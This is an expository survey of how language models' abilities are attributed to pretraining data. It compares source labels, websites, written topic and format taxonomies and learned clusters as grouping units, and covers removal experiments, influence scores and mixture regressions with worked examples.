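# Source labels versus learned clusters as units for attributing language models' abilities and behaviour to pretraining data

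## What it means to attribute a model's abilities to groups of training text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It acquires most of its general abilities in pretraining, when an optimisation procedure runs through an enormous body of text, the corpus. After each batch of text, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions) to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The loss, which measures how low a probability the model gave the true next token, falls as training proceeds. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, regard repeated full runs with different corpora as prohibitively expensive at this scale, counting both computation and the cost of acquiring and processing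 the text.

Training-data attribution is the study of which parts of a corpus caused a trained model's abilities and habits. A web page may agree with something a model wrote without having contributed to it, so *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates "contributive" attribution (how training text shaped the model) from "corroborative" attribution (which texts support an output).

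In principle one could measure the effect of every document separately, but an exact measurement for one document means training another model without it, and there are far too many documents for that. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, worked with 200 billion tokens of cleaned text from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes copies of web pages, and current corpora run to trillions. Even with estimates that need little compute, a reader given scores for millions of pages would still have to work out what the high-scoring pages had in common. Researchers therefore assign effects to groups of documents. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, explain that giving all documents in a group the same weight means making one decision per group instead of one per document, but no setting of the group weights can then pick out a good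 document inside a bad group.

### One document, several groups

A partition divides the corpus into groups so that each document belongs to exactly one. Four documents can be partitioned in 15 ways and ten documents in 115,975, so the corpus alone does not determine which partition to use. Papers often call a group a "domain", as if it were a natural region of the text, but Xu and colleagues define a domain as one group in whatever partition a method adopts.

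Suppose a corpus contains a physics tutorial from a hobby website, with worked exercises on falling bodies. If researchers group text by source, meaning the dataset or crawl it came from, the tutorial belongs to "Common Crawl", along with news reports, shop listings and several million other pages. If they group it by website instead, the tutorial shares a group with only a handful of pages. Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 website names with more than a thousand documents each in their corpus and 14.7 million with fewer, and judged websites too fine a unit.

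A written taxonomy is a list of categories that people have drawn up in advance. Wettig and colleagues wrote two with 24 categories each, one for topics (what a page is about) and one for formats (what kind of page it is). They note that their own paper would be "Science & Technology" by topic and "Academic Writing" by format. The physics tutorial would have the same topic as the paper, but its format would be "Tutorials", which also includes cooking recipes.

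In a partition by clusters, a program groups texts that resemble one another. The tutorial might belong to cluster 17, which has no name until somebody reads a sample of its texts and proposes one. The remaining kind of group depends on the language model itself, because the program puts documents together when training on them would push the model's parameters in similar directions. These groups are also numbered rather than named, and the tutorial could land with other physics pages or with worked answers from a mathematics forum.

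So if a model gets some of its skill at mechanics problems from pages like this one, that skill will be attributed to Common Crawl, to science, to tutorials or to cluster 17, depending on how somebody chose to group the text before measuring anything.

Clustering requires a numerical measure of how similar texts are, which embeddings provide. An embedding is a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers, that a separate model computes from a text. That model is trained to give texts with similar content vectors that lie close together. Wettig and colleagues used an embedding model with 140 million parameters that can process up to 8,192 tokens of a page, then used the standard k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into a chosen number of clusters. Matlin and colleagues stress that the embedding model is not the language model under study, so a group that is coherent in the embedding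 model's vectors need not correspond to any distinction the language model makes.

To see how far two partitions agree, researchers often use normalized mutual information, or NMI. For partitions $A$ and $B$ of the same documents,

$$\mathrm{NMI}(A;B)=\frac{2\,I(A;B)}{H(A)+H(B)}$$

Here $H(A)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$ is the entropy of $A$, where $p(a)$ is the share of documents in group $a$. It measures the uncertainty about which group in $A$ a random document belongs to. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is how much that uncertainty drops once the document's group in $B$ is known. It equals $H(A)+H(B)-H(A,B)$, where $H(A,B)$ is the entropy of the two labels taken together. NMI is 0 when the partitions are unrelated and 1 when they are identical apart from group names.

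For example, a corpus might contain four documents: the physics tutorial, a physics paper, a recipe and an interview with an actor. Only the tutorial and the paper have science as their topic, and only the tutorial and the recipe have the tutorial format. Knowing a document's topic doesn't help in guessing its format, so the NMI between topic and format is 0. If a clustering program puts the interview in one cluster and the other three documents in another, the topic labels have an entropy of 1 bit, the clusters have 0.81 bits and the two combined have 1.5 bits. The mutual information between topic and cluster is therefore 0.31 bits, and the NMI is 2 × 0.31 / 1.81, or about 0.34.

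On their real corpus, Wettig and colleagues found a normalized mutual information (NMI) of about 0.10 between topics and formats. The NMI between 24 embedding clusters and topics was 0.46, but between the clusters and formats it was only 0.13. The clusters therefore largely reflected subject matter and would barely separate a physics tutorial from a physics paper. Xu and colleagues partitioned a single sample of 115,839 documents by source, by embedding and by gradient. The embedding clusters and gradient clusters agreed with each other less than either agreed with the source groups.

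### Removing a group and retraining

Scoring a group of training text requires a target, which is a number measured on the trained model, such as its loss on a set of physics problems or its rate of toxic replies. The target can be written as $f(\theta)$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. Below, $f$ is a loss, so lower is better.

The most direct score is the removal effect. Train a model on the whole corpus $D$, train another on the corpus without group $S$, and subtract:

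$$I(S)=f(\theta_{D\setminus S})-f(\theta_D)$$

If the result is positive, the model did worse without the group, so the group had been helping. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity as the ground truth for testing estimates that need less compute. This quantity measures what the group contributed, given the rest of the corpus. If a thousand physics textbooks remain, removing the tutorials may change very little, even though the tutorials alone would have taught a model a good deal.

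Measuring a group's effect by retraining takes one extra training run per group, and in practice more, because two runs on identical text also differ by chance and only repeated runs can separate the group's effect from that noise. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammatical generalization in language models, the retraining needed to check the attributions took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Heo and colleagues computed their ground truth only for small models, the largest a nine-layer image classifier.

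The word "remove" is also ambiguous. A developer with a fixed budget of training tokens will replace the removed text with other text, so the effect depends partly on the replacement. Matlin and colleagues hold that the replacement text and the budget are part of any claim about the effect of removing text. I find this hard to dispute, because "removing tutorials lowers the score by two points" is incomplete without them.

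### Adding up influence scores

An influence score is an estimate of how much the target would change if one document's weight in training changed slightly. To get from there to a group, start with a corpus of $N$ documents, each with weight $1/N$ in the training loss. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to every document in group $S$. At $\varepsilon=0$ nothing has changed. At $\varepsilon=-1/N$ the group's weight has dropped to zero, which amounts to removal. Removal is thus the far end of a path, and the influence method consists in measuring the slope at the near end and extending it in a straight line. The method uses a straight line twice, once for how the parameters move as $\varepsilon$ changes and once for how the target moves with the parameters. The result is

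$$\hat I(S)=\sum_{z\in S}\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

where $\ell(z,\theta)$ is the loss on document $z$. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$ is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise that loss fastest, $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the same for the target, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Roughly, a document scores high when learning it and improving on the target call for the same change of parameters.

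This replaces retraining with one gradient for each document plus an approximation to $H$, which is far too large to compute exactly for a language model. Once each document has a score, regrouping the documents under any partition takes almost no extra computation, because a group's score is the sum of its documents' scores. Heo and colleagues point out that this additivity comes from the linear approximation and is not a property of the true removal effect.

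Adding documents' attribution scores can rank groups differently from averaging them. Suppose ten million crawled pages score 0.001 each and five thousand physics tutorials score 0.5 each, in arbitrary units. The crawl ranks first by sum, with 10,000 against 2,500, but the tutorials' average is 500 times higher. The sum estimates the whole group's contribution to the model, and the average estimates that of a typical document. Both can be close to zero for a group whose documents have large effects, if their positive and negative scores cancel.

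Another option is to look only at the highest- and lowest-scoring training examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler score, the alignment between a training example's gradient and the target's. It scored the training text of Pythia, a family of open language models, and examined which groups made up the top and bottom 5% of examples. The ranking depended heavily on the target. With held-out science text as the target, science examples were concentrated at the top early in training, and the pattern grew more diffuse later. With books or hobbies as the target, examples from science and technical fields were over-represented at the bottom early on.

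### Regressing performance on proportions

Data mixing means choosing how much training text to draw from each group. A mixture is a list of nonnegative proportions $w_1,\dots,w_K$ that add up to one. Training on a mixture produces a model that can be scored, so performance is a function of the proportions. One can try to learn that function from many examples that each take little compute to produce.

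Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, did this with proxy models, small models that stand in for a larger one. They used 17 named components of the Pile, a public corpus that includes Wikipedia, GitHub and a web crawl, and drew random mixtures of them, some fairly even and some concentrated on a few components. On each of 512 mixtures they trained a model with one million parameters for one billion tokens. Then they fitted

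$$y=\omega_0+\omega_1w_1+\dots+\omega_Kw_K+\epsilon$$

where $y$ is the loss of a proxy on some target, $\epsilon$ is the error of the fit, and the coefficients $\omega_i$ are what a reader would use for attribution.

Only the differences between these coefficients are meaningful. The proportions add up to one, so raising one share must lower another, and adding the same constant to every $\omega_i$ while subtracting it from $\omega_0$ leaves all predictions unchanged. Suppose the fit gives −0.2 for tutorials, −0.5 for encyclopedias and +0.4 for forum chat. Moving one percent of the budget to tutorials lowers the predicted loss by 0.006 if it comes from chat, but raises it by 0.003 if it comes from encyclopedias.

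Liu and colleagues estimated that their 512 proxies took about 2% of the computation for one training run of a model with a billion parameters. Xu and colleagues estimated 8.9% for the same method, a higher figure mostly because they assumed a shorter run for the large model. For another method, which used 103 much larger proxies, they estimated 367%. Changing the partition normally requires new proxies, whereas influence scores can be reused.

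Using small models saves compute but introduces a bias, since a small model can only approximate how a large one responds to a mixture. Liu and colleagues tested this on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on unseen mixtures. The linear formula's ranking of the mixtures had a correlation of 0.88 with their true order, and a more flexible method that fits decision trees reached 0.97. These results are good for choosing mixtures but slightly awkward for attribution, because the better predictor has no coefficients to read, and the gap between the two suggests that a group's effect depends on what else is in the mixture.

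### Why the scores disagree

Matlin and colleagues treat removing text, changing its weight slightly and replacing one mixture with another as separate counterfactuals, and hold that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. The scores above correspond fairly well to these counterfactuals, but it is easy to construct cases where they do not.

Diminishing returns alone can make the effect of removing a group of training examples differ from the sum of their individual influence scores. Suppose the loss on physics problems is $1/(1+n/100)$, where $n$ is the number of physics tutorials in the corpus, and the corpus has 900. The loss is then 0.1. Removing one tutorial raises it by about 0.0001, so the summed score for the group is about 0.09. Removing all of them raises the loss to 1, so the true effect is 0.9. The estimate is ten times too small, even though every gradient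 is exact, because the loss curve is much flatter at 900 tutorials than near zero. Heo and colleagues compared the two quantities on small models, using groups of similar examples as a deliberately hard test, and found that the rank correlation ranged from strong on an easy digit-recognition task to near zero on harder tasks.

The regression coefficient differs from both the effect of removing a group and the influence score because it assumes a fixed token budget. Forum chat may well help a model, in that removing it without replacement gives a worse one. It can still have an unfavourable coefficient, because each token of chat displaces a token of something better. The regression also summarises performance over a wide range of proportions, while the influence score describes small changes around one trained model. That range varies between groups, since Liu and colleagues tied their random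 mixtures to the amount of text available and small components seldom received large shares. In their regression, a larger share of PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers that makes up well under 1% of the Pile, predicted gains on every other component. They called this non-obvious, and I would also treat it as something of an extrapolation because so few mixtures would have contained a large share of PhilPapers.

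Influence scores can also differ from the effect of leaving text out of training, because they usually refer to one checkpoint, a saved state of the model. Matlin and colleagues note that text that helped form an ability early in training may contribute little once the model has the ability. Its score at the final checkpoint can then be small, even though a model trained without the text would be worse.

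Most experiments that compare one kind of group with another come from data mixing, which aims to find a good mixture of training text. If reweighting the groups produces a better model, the partition is useful for adjusting the mixture. However, the improvement is only indirect evidence of how much of the original model's ability came from each group.

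## Grouping by source, website or dataset name

A provenance label is metadata that records where a text came from, such as the name of a dataset, a crawl or a website. These labels usually exist before any attribution study begins, because the builders of earlier corpora gathered text from one named source at a time. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes the Pile as 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including code repositories, legal texts, archives of research papers and one web crawl. SlimPajama, a cleaned version of the RedPajama corpus, has seven sources. Chen and colleagues note that studies of data mixing often use such sources as their groups.

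Source labels reveal less when more of the corpus is web text. In Longpre and colleagues' table of 17 well-known models, web pages made up 38% of the training text for GPT-J, 82% for GPT-3 and all of it for GPT-2. Source names therefore divide GPT-J's corpus into sizeable parts but can't divide GPT-2's. Newer open corpora are more like GPT-2's. Wettig and colleagues point out that FineWeb and DCLM, which contain trillions of tokens, come from Common Crawl alone, and that the Wikipedia or Stack Overflow text some builders still add is small by comparison. For a model trained on such a corpus, attribution by dataset name would trace every ability to the same source.

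### Websites

Every page in a crawl has an address, so the website name is always available as a finer label. The difficulty is that text is spread unevenly over websites. Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 large websites and 14.7 million small ones. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found a similar skew in DCLM, where the most frequent 0.2% of website names covered 41.6% of the text and the most frequent 2% covered 65.1%.

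This causes problems for every way of scoring groups. Removing each large website in turn would take 18,500 training runs. A regression on proportions would have to fit 18,500 coefficients, compared with 17 in RegMix. Influence scores can still be added up for each website, but the total for a website with six pages depends on six noisy estimates, and hardly anyone would recognise the names in the resulting ranking.

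Website boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. A blogging service typically gives each blog its own address, so one person's diary forms a group, while a forum with a million contributors is also a single group.

### What else a source label carries

Text from one source tends to share many properties besides its subject. Longpre and colleagues measured several of them in the Pile. Its books were the longest and most readable documents, and contained the most toxic language and the most personal information. Wikipedia text had about half the profanity of the average Pile document. Biomedical papers, code and academic writing scored low on an automatic quality filter trained to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites.

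Texts from the same source also share a type of author and a house style. Volunteers edit an encyclopedia to a common manual, for example, while strangers argue on a forum. The software that extracted the text also varies by source, and a model learns to predict whatever errors it leaves. Papers converted from PDF files may contain broken equations and stray page numbers, and web pages may contain leftover menus. Licensing affects which sentences are in a corpus, though not what each sentence teaches. Longpre and colleagues observe that it largely determines what goes into public corpora, so "books" in a corpus means the books that its builders could obtain.

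Date is the property with the best experimental evidence. Longpre and colleagues rebuilt C4, a filtered snapshot of Common Crawl, with cutoffs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on particular tasks) with news, Twitter and science data sorted by year. Performance fell as the gap between the pretraining text and the test data grew, whether the pretraining text was older or newer. A one-year gap in pretraining lowered performance about a seventh as much as a one-year gap in fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test data did not remove the loss. Models with 20 million parameters showed almost none of this effect, so estimates of a source's value made with very small proxy models may miss it.

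These bundled properties are an advantage for some questions. If a model has picked up a tone, a formatting habit or a tendency to insult, the cause may well be a community of writers, which a label such as "science" would miss. For questions about knowledge, the same properties are confounds. If a model does worse on medical questions after researchers remove a collection of medical papers, the loss could come from missing facts, missing practice with the prose of abstracts, or missing text from particular years, and the source label cannot separate these. A researcher would have to vary one property while holding the others fixed, as the rebuilt versions of C4 roughly did for date.

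### Removing whole sources

Longpre and colleagues also ran the removal experiment directly. They merged the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups, chosen as kinds of text that a developer could license or collect more of, and left the groups at their natural sizes. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full Pile and nine more that each left out one group. They then fine-tuned every model on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, and tested it on 27 other question-answering datasets in seven categories. The table gives the change relative to the model trained on the full Pile.

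| Group removed | Share of the Pile | All questions | Academic questions | Biomedical questions | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8% | −5.9% | −4.6% | −2.1% |
| Code and maths | 19.1% | −0.1% | +1.2% | −1.2% | +0.6% |
| PubMed | 14.9% | −1.2% | −1.5% | −5.8% | −0.2% |
| Academic | 12.9% | +0.2% | +2.2% | −0.9% | −1.2% |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.6% | +0.8% | +0.4% | +0.8% |
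| Books | 6.9% | −2.7% | −1.6% | 0.0% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −1.4% | +0.6% | −1.0% | −5.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3% | +0.9% | +0.2% | +4.2% |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4% | +3.5% | +0.1% | +0.4% |

Removing Common Crawl caused the largest loss overall, but it was also the largest group. Relative to the amount of text removed, removing books caused the largest loss, about 0.4% for each percent of the corpus, roughly twice the figure for Common Crawl.

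Models answered academic questions slightly better when trained without the academic sources and clearly worse when trained without Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues suggest that Common Crawl, OpenWeb (another collection of web pages) and the books cover so many topics that plenty of academic material remains when the group called "Academic" is removed. If so, the small effect of removing that group is a poor measure of how much the models learned from academic writing, because much of it sat under other labels. Removing PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, had an effect closer to what its name suggests.

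These numbers are also noisy. Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, and all nine comparisons share a single baseline. Removing the social group, barely 1% of the text, changed the seven category scores by anything from −3.7% to +3.5%. All nine removals lowered the scores on questions drawn from the web, by between 2.5% and 6.3%, which suggests that the baseline model scored high in that category by chance. I would trust the result for Common Crawl, whose removal lowered scores in all seven categories, but I would not rank the groups in the middle. The toxicity results are also uncertain. The drop for books is an average of three measures, and most of it comes from one that fell from 4.6 to 4.0 with a margin of about 0.7 on each side.

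The experiment is now dated, since it used a small model and a corpus that few developers would choose today. Later work mostly changed the proportions of sources instead of deleting them. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one influential method, DoReMi. It compares a small proxy model with a reference model during training, gives more weight to the sources on which the proxy lags furthest behind, and uses the average of those weights for the large model. UtiliMax, which Chen and colleagues describe, is closer to the removal design. It estimates how useful each source is from a series of compute-intensive ablation runs, then picks a mixture as an investor picks a portfolio, balancing expected usefulness against risk. A companion method, MEDU, needs much less compute because it takes the usefulness estimates from existing language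 models, but those estimates are a model's judgement about a source instead of a measured effect of training on it.

### Ranking websites with existing models

Retraining is practical for nine groups but not for thousands. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, scored 9,841 websites without training any language model. They took 90 open models, with about 33 million to 9 billion parameters, from a public leaderboard. They computed each model's loss on 25 pages from every website that had at least 25 pages in a sample of web text. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss.) They measured the loss per byte because different models split text into different tokens. They also had every model's error on a set of benchmarks.

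A website gets a high score if the models that predict its text well also tend to do well on the benchmark:

$$\gamma_j=\sum_{k\neq l}\mathrm{sign}(y_k-y_l)\,\bigl(\mathrm{rank}_j(x_{k,j})-\mathrm{rank}_j(x_{l,j})\bigr)$$

Here $y_k$ is the benchmark error of model $k$, $x_{k,j}$ is its loss on website $j$, and $\mathrm{rank}_j$ is the position of that loss among all models' losses on that website. For example, models A, B and C are in order of increasing benchmark error. On a physics site, their losses rank 1, 2 and 3. The pairs AB, AC and BC contribute 1, 2 and 1, and the sum counts each pair twice, so the score is 8. On a shopping site, their losses rank 2, 3 and 1, so the worst model on the benchmark is the best at predicting the site's text, and the score is −4. Using ranks prevents one model with an extreme loss from dominating the score.

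Thrush and colleagues build a corpus by taking all the text from each website once, in descending order of score, until they have enough tokens. They justify this with a model in which benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of the losses on all websites. If the weights are not negative, training on text drawn in proportion to them lowers that sum, and therefore the predicted error. They also trained a simple classifier to tell chosen text from rejected text, which let them select single pages.

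Testing the method did require new training runs. Models with 160 million parameters trained on the selected text had an average rank of 1.75 across eight benchmarks in a comparison of seven selection methods, against 3.75 for no selection. Only a hand-built quality classifier did better, at 1.375, and it needed a language filter matched to each benchmark by hand. Thrush and colleagues then preregistered larger tests, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method beat the other methods when selecting from raw crawled text, and its lead grew with model size, but it gave no benefit on text that had already been heavily filtered. Most websites in the filtered text had scores between 0.29 and 0.33, so the scores barely distinguished them.

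This is an impressive way to choose text but a much weaker method of attribution, because nobody knows what most of the 90 models trained on. A low loss on a website does not show that a model trained on it, let alone that this training produced the benchmark score. Thrush and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show how a training mixture affects the losses. Better models also predict nearly all text better. A model's unweighted average loss over all websites predicted its benchmark rank almost as well as the fitted weights did. The largest differences among websites in the loss data reflected their language and how predictable their text was.

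The lists of top websites support this doubt. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the ten highest-scoring websites included two children's hospitals, an animal hospital and several opticians. For the aggregate of 22 benchmarks, the top ten included the British and Australian weather services, a currency-rate site and a site with mathematics problems. Some of these make sense in hindsight, but it seems unlikely that 90 models learned their science from opticians' websites.

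### Models that can use the labels

Ordinary pretraining gives the model no source labels. Gao and colleagues added them by putting the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model could use the name but did not have to predict it. They left the names out for the last 10%, because a model trained with them throughout did much worse without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for standard training. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

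Replacing each website name with a random string left the average at 56.7%, so the benefit came from knowing which documents belonged together, not from the meaning of names such as "Wikipedia" or "4chan". Cruder labels helped less. The average was 56.2% with only the ending of the address, such as "org", and marking all but the most frequent websites as "unknown" also lost part of the gain. The millions of small websites that complicate attribution therefore seem to carry usable information.

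The labels also gave some control over behaviour. On a test of commonsense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made its output much less toxic. These results are reasonable evidence that a model trained with source labels can associate behaviours with sources. It is less clear whether a normally trained model does so. When Gao and colleagues gave one addresses suited to each task, its benchmark average rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%, although Wikipedia's address also made its output less toxic.

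These results do not show that source is a better grouping than subject. Replacing each document's website name with a two- or three-word topic written by a language model gave an average of 56.6%, practically the same. Gao and colleagues made single runs and do not know why the labels help. The model may learn which groups deserve more attention, or it may organise what it learns more neatly.

### Why keep source labels at all

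Source labels have strong practical advantages. A website name comes with the page and takes no extra computation, whereas the topic labels in the last experiment took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as training the model itself. Two researchers with the same corpus will get identical source groups, because they don't have to choose an embedding model or settle borderline cases. Above all, developers can act on a source. They can license a collection, which they can't do with a learned cluster, and they can stop crawling a website or delete a dataset. Knowing a source's effect helps them make these decisions.

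A source label is exact only about the route by which a copy of a text reached the corpus, and the same text can arrive by several routes. The crawled text in C4, for instance, includes Wikipedia pages. Deleting the collection called "Wikipedia" from a corpus that also includes a crawl may therefore leave much of Wikipedia in place. If the corpus builder removes duplicates first, the order of processing may determine which source label a duplicated page keeps.

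The main objection is that a single source mixes useful and useless text. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 9% of C4's documents that their quality filter rated worst, question-answering scores rose by 2.5% on average, and by more than 6% on academic and biomedical questions. When they instead removed the best-rated 27%, the scores fell by 3.1%. These results also come from single runs, but one score for all of C4 would hide the difference. Thrush and colleagues found a smaller effect with websites, where choosing individual pages worked slightly better than choosing whole sites.

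## Grouping by a written taxonomy of topics and formats

A written taxonomy can divide even a corpus from a single crawl, because it gives every page a readable label regardless of its site. But somebody has to choose the categories, and a program has to apply them to the whole corpus. Wettig and colleagues describe both steps in detail for their two taxonomies, which they call WebOrganizer.

### Drafting the categories

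Wettig and colleagues wanted a small number of categories that people would recognise, each with a reasonable share of the corpus. They drafted coarse definitions of topics and formats from themes shared by the web directory curlie.org, the categories of Google's AdSense advertising service, the Wikipedia ontology, and a list of the most frequent websites. They then had the language model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct sort sample pages into the draft categories, and they read the results and revised the definitions until they settled on 24 topics and 24 formats.

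Much of the revision consisted of merging rare categories and writing rules for borderline pages. Financial crime, for instance, goes under "Finance & Business" rather than "Crime & Law". The resulting topics are fairly even in size, from 8.1% of the corpus for entertainment to 1.1% for adult content. The formats are much less even, with personal blogs at 22.9% and FAQ pages at 0.4%.

### Labelling the corpus

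To label a page, Wettig and colleagues gave the large model the page's text and web address, the 24 lettered definitions in random order, and five worked examples of ambiguous pages. The model had to answer with the letter of the most prominent category. They recorded the probability of each letter, so a page could be 70% "Tutorials" and 20% "Academic Writing".

Labelling 200 billion tokens this way would have taken a huge amount of compute, so they trained two small classifiers to imitate the large model, one for topics and one for formats. Each started from the 140-million-parameter embedding model they also used for clustering. They trained it first on a million pages labelled by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which needs far less compute, and then on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405-billion-parameter model. The training target was the large model's full set of probabilities, so the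 classifiers could also learn where its labels were uncertain.

They checked the classifiers on 10,000 other pages. The table gives the percentage of pages to which the classifier and the large model assigned the same category, both overall and for the category with the lowest agreement.

| Classifier | Topics, average | Topics, worst category | Formats, average | Formats, worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
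| Final version | 93.5 | 87.1 | 91.8 | 80.5 |
| Without two-stage training | 91.8 | 84.3 | 90.2 | 74.1 |
| Without web addresses | 92.1 | 86.0 | 88.9 | 80.2 |

These figures measure agreement with another model, not with people. They also exclude pages where the large model gave its first choice a probability below 75%, which were 14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats. Agreement over all pages could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 94% for topics and from 73% to 94% for formats, though the upper end is unlikely because the excluded pages are the hard ones. Even on the remaining pages, shuffling the definitions and examples changed about 2% of the large model's own topic labels and 3% of its format labels.

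Hiding the web address lowered the format classifier's score by 2.9 points and the topic classifier's by 1.4. Format labels therefore partly reflect where a page came from, even though the prompt included a warning against relying on simple patterns in the address, such as "/blog/".

### How far people agree

*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) applied the same topics and formats to Romanian and compared language models' labels with a human's. One master's student labelled 100 texts, half of them Romanian web pages and half translations from English. The best of the 12 models tested matched the student's topic on 73 texts, and the model chosen to label a million more texts matched on 69. With so few texts, each figure is uncertain by about nine points either way, and a second student might not have agreed with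 the first any more often than the models did.

Negoiță and colleagues also found that a larger share of Romanian web text was about finance, health and politics, while a larger share of English web text was about software, education and jobs. Since a different classifier labelled each language, some of this difference may come from the classifiers.

People disagree even about much simpler taxonomies. Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Babbar26 main × genre*, sorted web pages in five languages into five genres: articles, lists, landing pages, pages about a single item, and pages that require the user to do something. Two sets of labels agreed on 84.5% of 1,110 pages. Agreement rose to 97.1% after they added rules for ambiguous cases and reviewed the pages again. They cite lower figures for finer taxonomies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, a Slovene corpus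 with 24 genres reached 0.71, and an English one reached 0.66 with eight main categories and 0.53 with 56 subcategories.

The jump to 97.1% shows that written rules make labels consistent, but the rules can still be arbitrary. Here they put layout before commercial purpose, so a shop page with a grid of products counts as a list. The study also provides little evidence about differences between languages, as 68% of the pages were English and only 15 pages were Italian.

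### What label errors do to a group's score

Classifier errors matter most for small groups. In a million pages with the shares that Wettig and colleagues found, 4,000 would be FAQs and 229,000 would be personal blogs. If a classifier recognised 80% of the FAQs and wrongly labelled 0.2% of the other pages as FAQs, the FAQ group would contain 3,200 real FAQs and 1,992 other pages, so 38% of the group would be mislabelled. With the same error rates, under 1% of the personal blog group would be mislabelled.

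If a real FAQ has an average influence score of 0.5 and any other page 0.05, the labelled group averages 0.33. Its summed score falls proportionally less, from 2,000 to about 1,700, because the scores of the wrongly included pages partly offset those of the missing FAQs. The error can be much larger in a removal experiment, because deleting everything labelled "FAQ" leaves 800 real FAQs in the corpus. If the loss on some task were $1/(1+n/100)$, as in the earlier example of the physics tutorials, it would rise only to 0.11 with those 800 left, but to 1 with all 4,000 removed. The measured effect would be about a tenth of the true one.

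Real errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across categories. A classifier will probably confuse a tutorial with a customer support page more often than with a poem, which brings the scores of similar categories closer together.

Classification errors matter less for data mixing than for attribution. If a regression on proportions finds that more text from the group "FAQ" lowers the loss, anyone who draws more text with the same classifier can expect the same benefit, even though some of the pages are not FAQs. But the coefficient does not measure the effect of FAQs alone, since the misclassified pages may also contribute to it.

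One remedy is to merge categories that the classifier confuses. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), which presents a language model for Polish, used a simple classifier based on word counts that reached 78% accuracy on held-out text. It merged the classifier's labels into eight broad categories and reported the resulting shares as approximate. Merging removes the errors between the merged categories but gives a coarser answer. The classifier had also learned its subjects from about 15 gigabytes of text from public sources that could be matched to a subject. Its law category therefore reflects the style of whichever legal sources were included, so topic labels can still carry properties of the sources other than their subject.

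### Why there are two axes

A single list of categories tends to mix subjects with kinds of text. The eight Polish categories include both news, a kind of text, and law and public affairs, a subject, so a report on a trial could go in either. Wettig and colleagues avoid this by classifying topic and format separately.

Topic and format are nearly independent, with an NMI of about 0.10. Wettig and colleagues also found that most pairs of labels occur about as often as they would by chance, with understandable exceptions such as documentation about software development. Topics and formats can therefore be crossed into 24 × 24 = 576 groups without leaving most of them empty. Science makes up 4.1% of the corpus and tutorials 3.6%, so if the two were independent, science tutorials would make up about 0.15%, or some 300 million of the 200 billion tokens.

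Crossing topics with formats can reveal effects that neither list shows alone. Suppose science tutorials have an influence score of 1 on physics problems and every other page scores 0. Only 3.6% of science pages are tutorials, so science pages average 0.036, and tutorials average 0.041. Both averages look negligible, but the crossed table shows that the influence comes from science tutorials.

However, 576 groups are too many for a regression on a few hundred proxy models. Wettig and colleagues expected a search over that many proportions to be expensive and sensitive to noise, so they found weights for topics and formats separately and multiplied them:

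$$\tilde P(\text{topic},\text{format})=\tilde P_T(\text{topic})\,\tilde P_F(\text{format})$$

This assumes more than the NMI supports. Labels that are independent in the corpus can still interact in their effect on a model, as they do in the example of the physics problems. Tripling the weight of both science and tutorials would give science tutorials nine times their old weight, which is useful, but it would also triple the weight of science news and knitting tutorials, which have no effect. The combined mixture produced a better model than either list alone, but that does not show that the weight of each of the 576 groups measures that group's effect.

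Taxonomies can also group pages by properties other than topic and format. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar et al., 2026) extends Essential-Web, a twelve-field taxonomy of web text that includes a subject hierarchy and a list of document types. The paper adds timeliness (how soon a page's information goes out of date) and cultural specificity (how closely its content depends on one place or culture). Neither had an NMI above 0.21 with any existing field. But two partitions can have a low NMI overall while particular groups in them nearly coincide. For example, news and editorials made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive pages, and reference and educational documents made up 84.3% of those that never go out of date. A score for news articles may therefore be largely a score for text that dates quickly.

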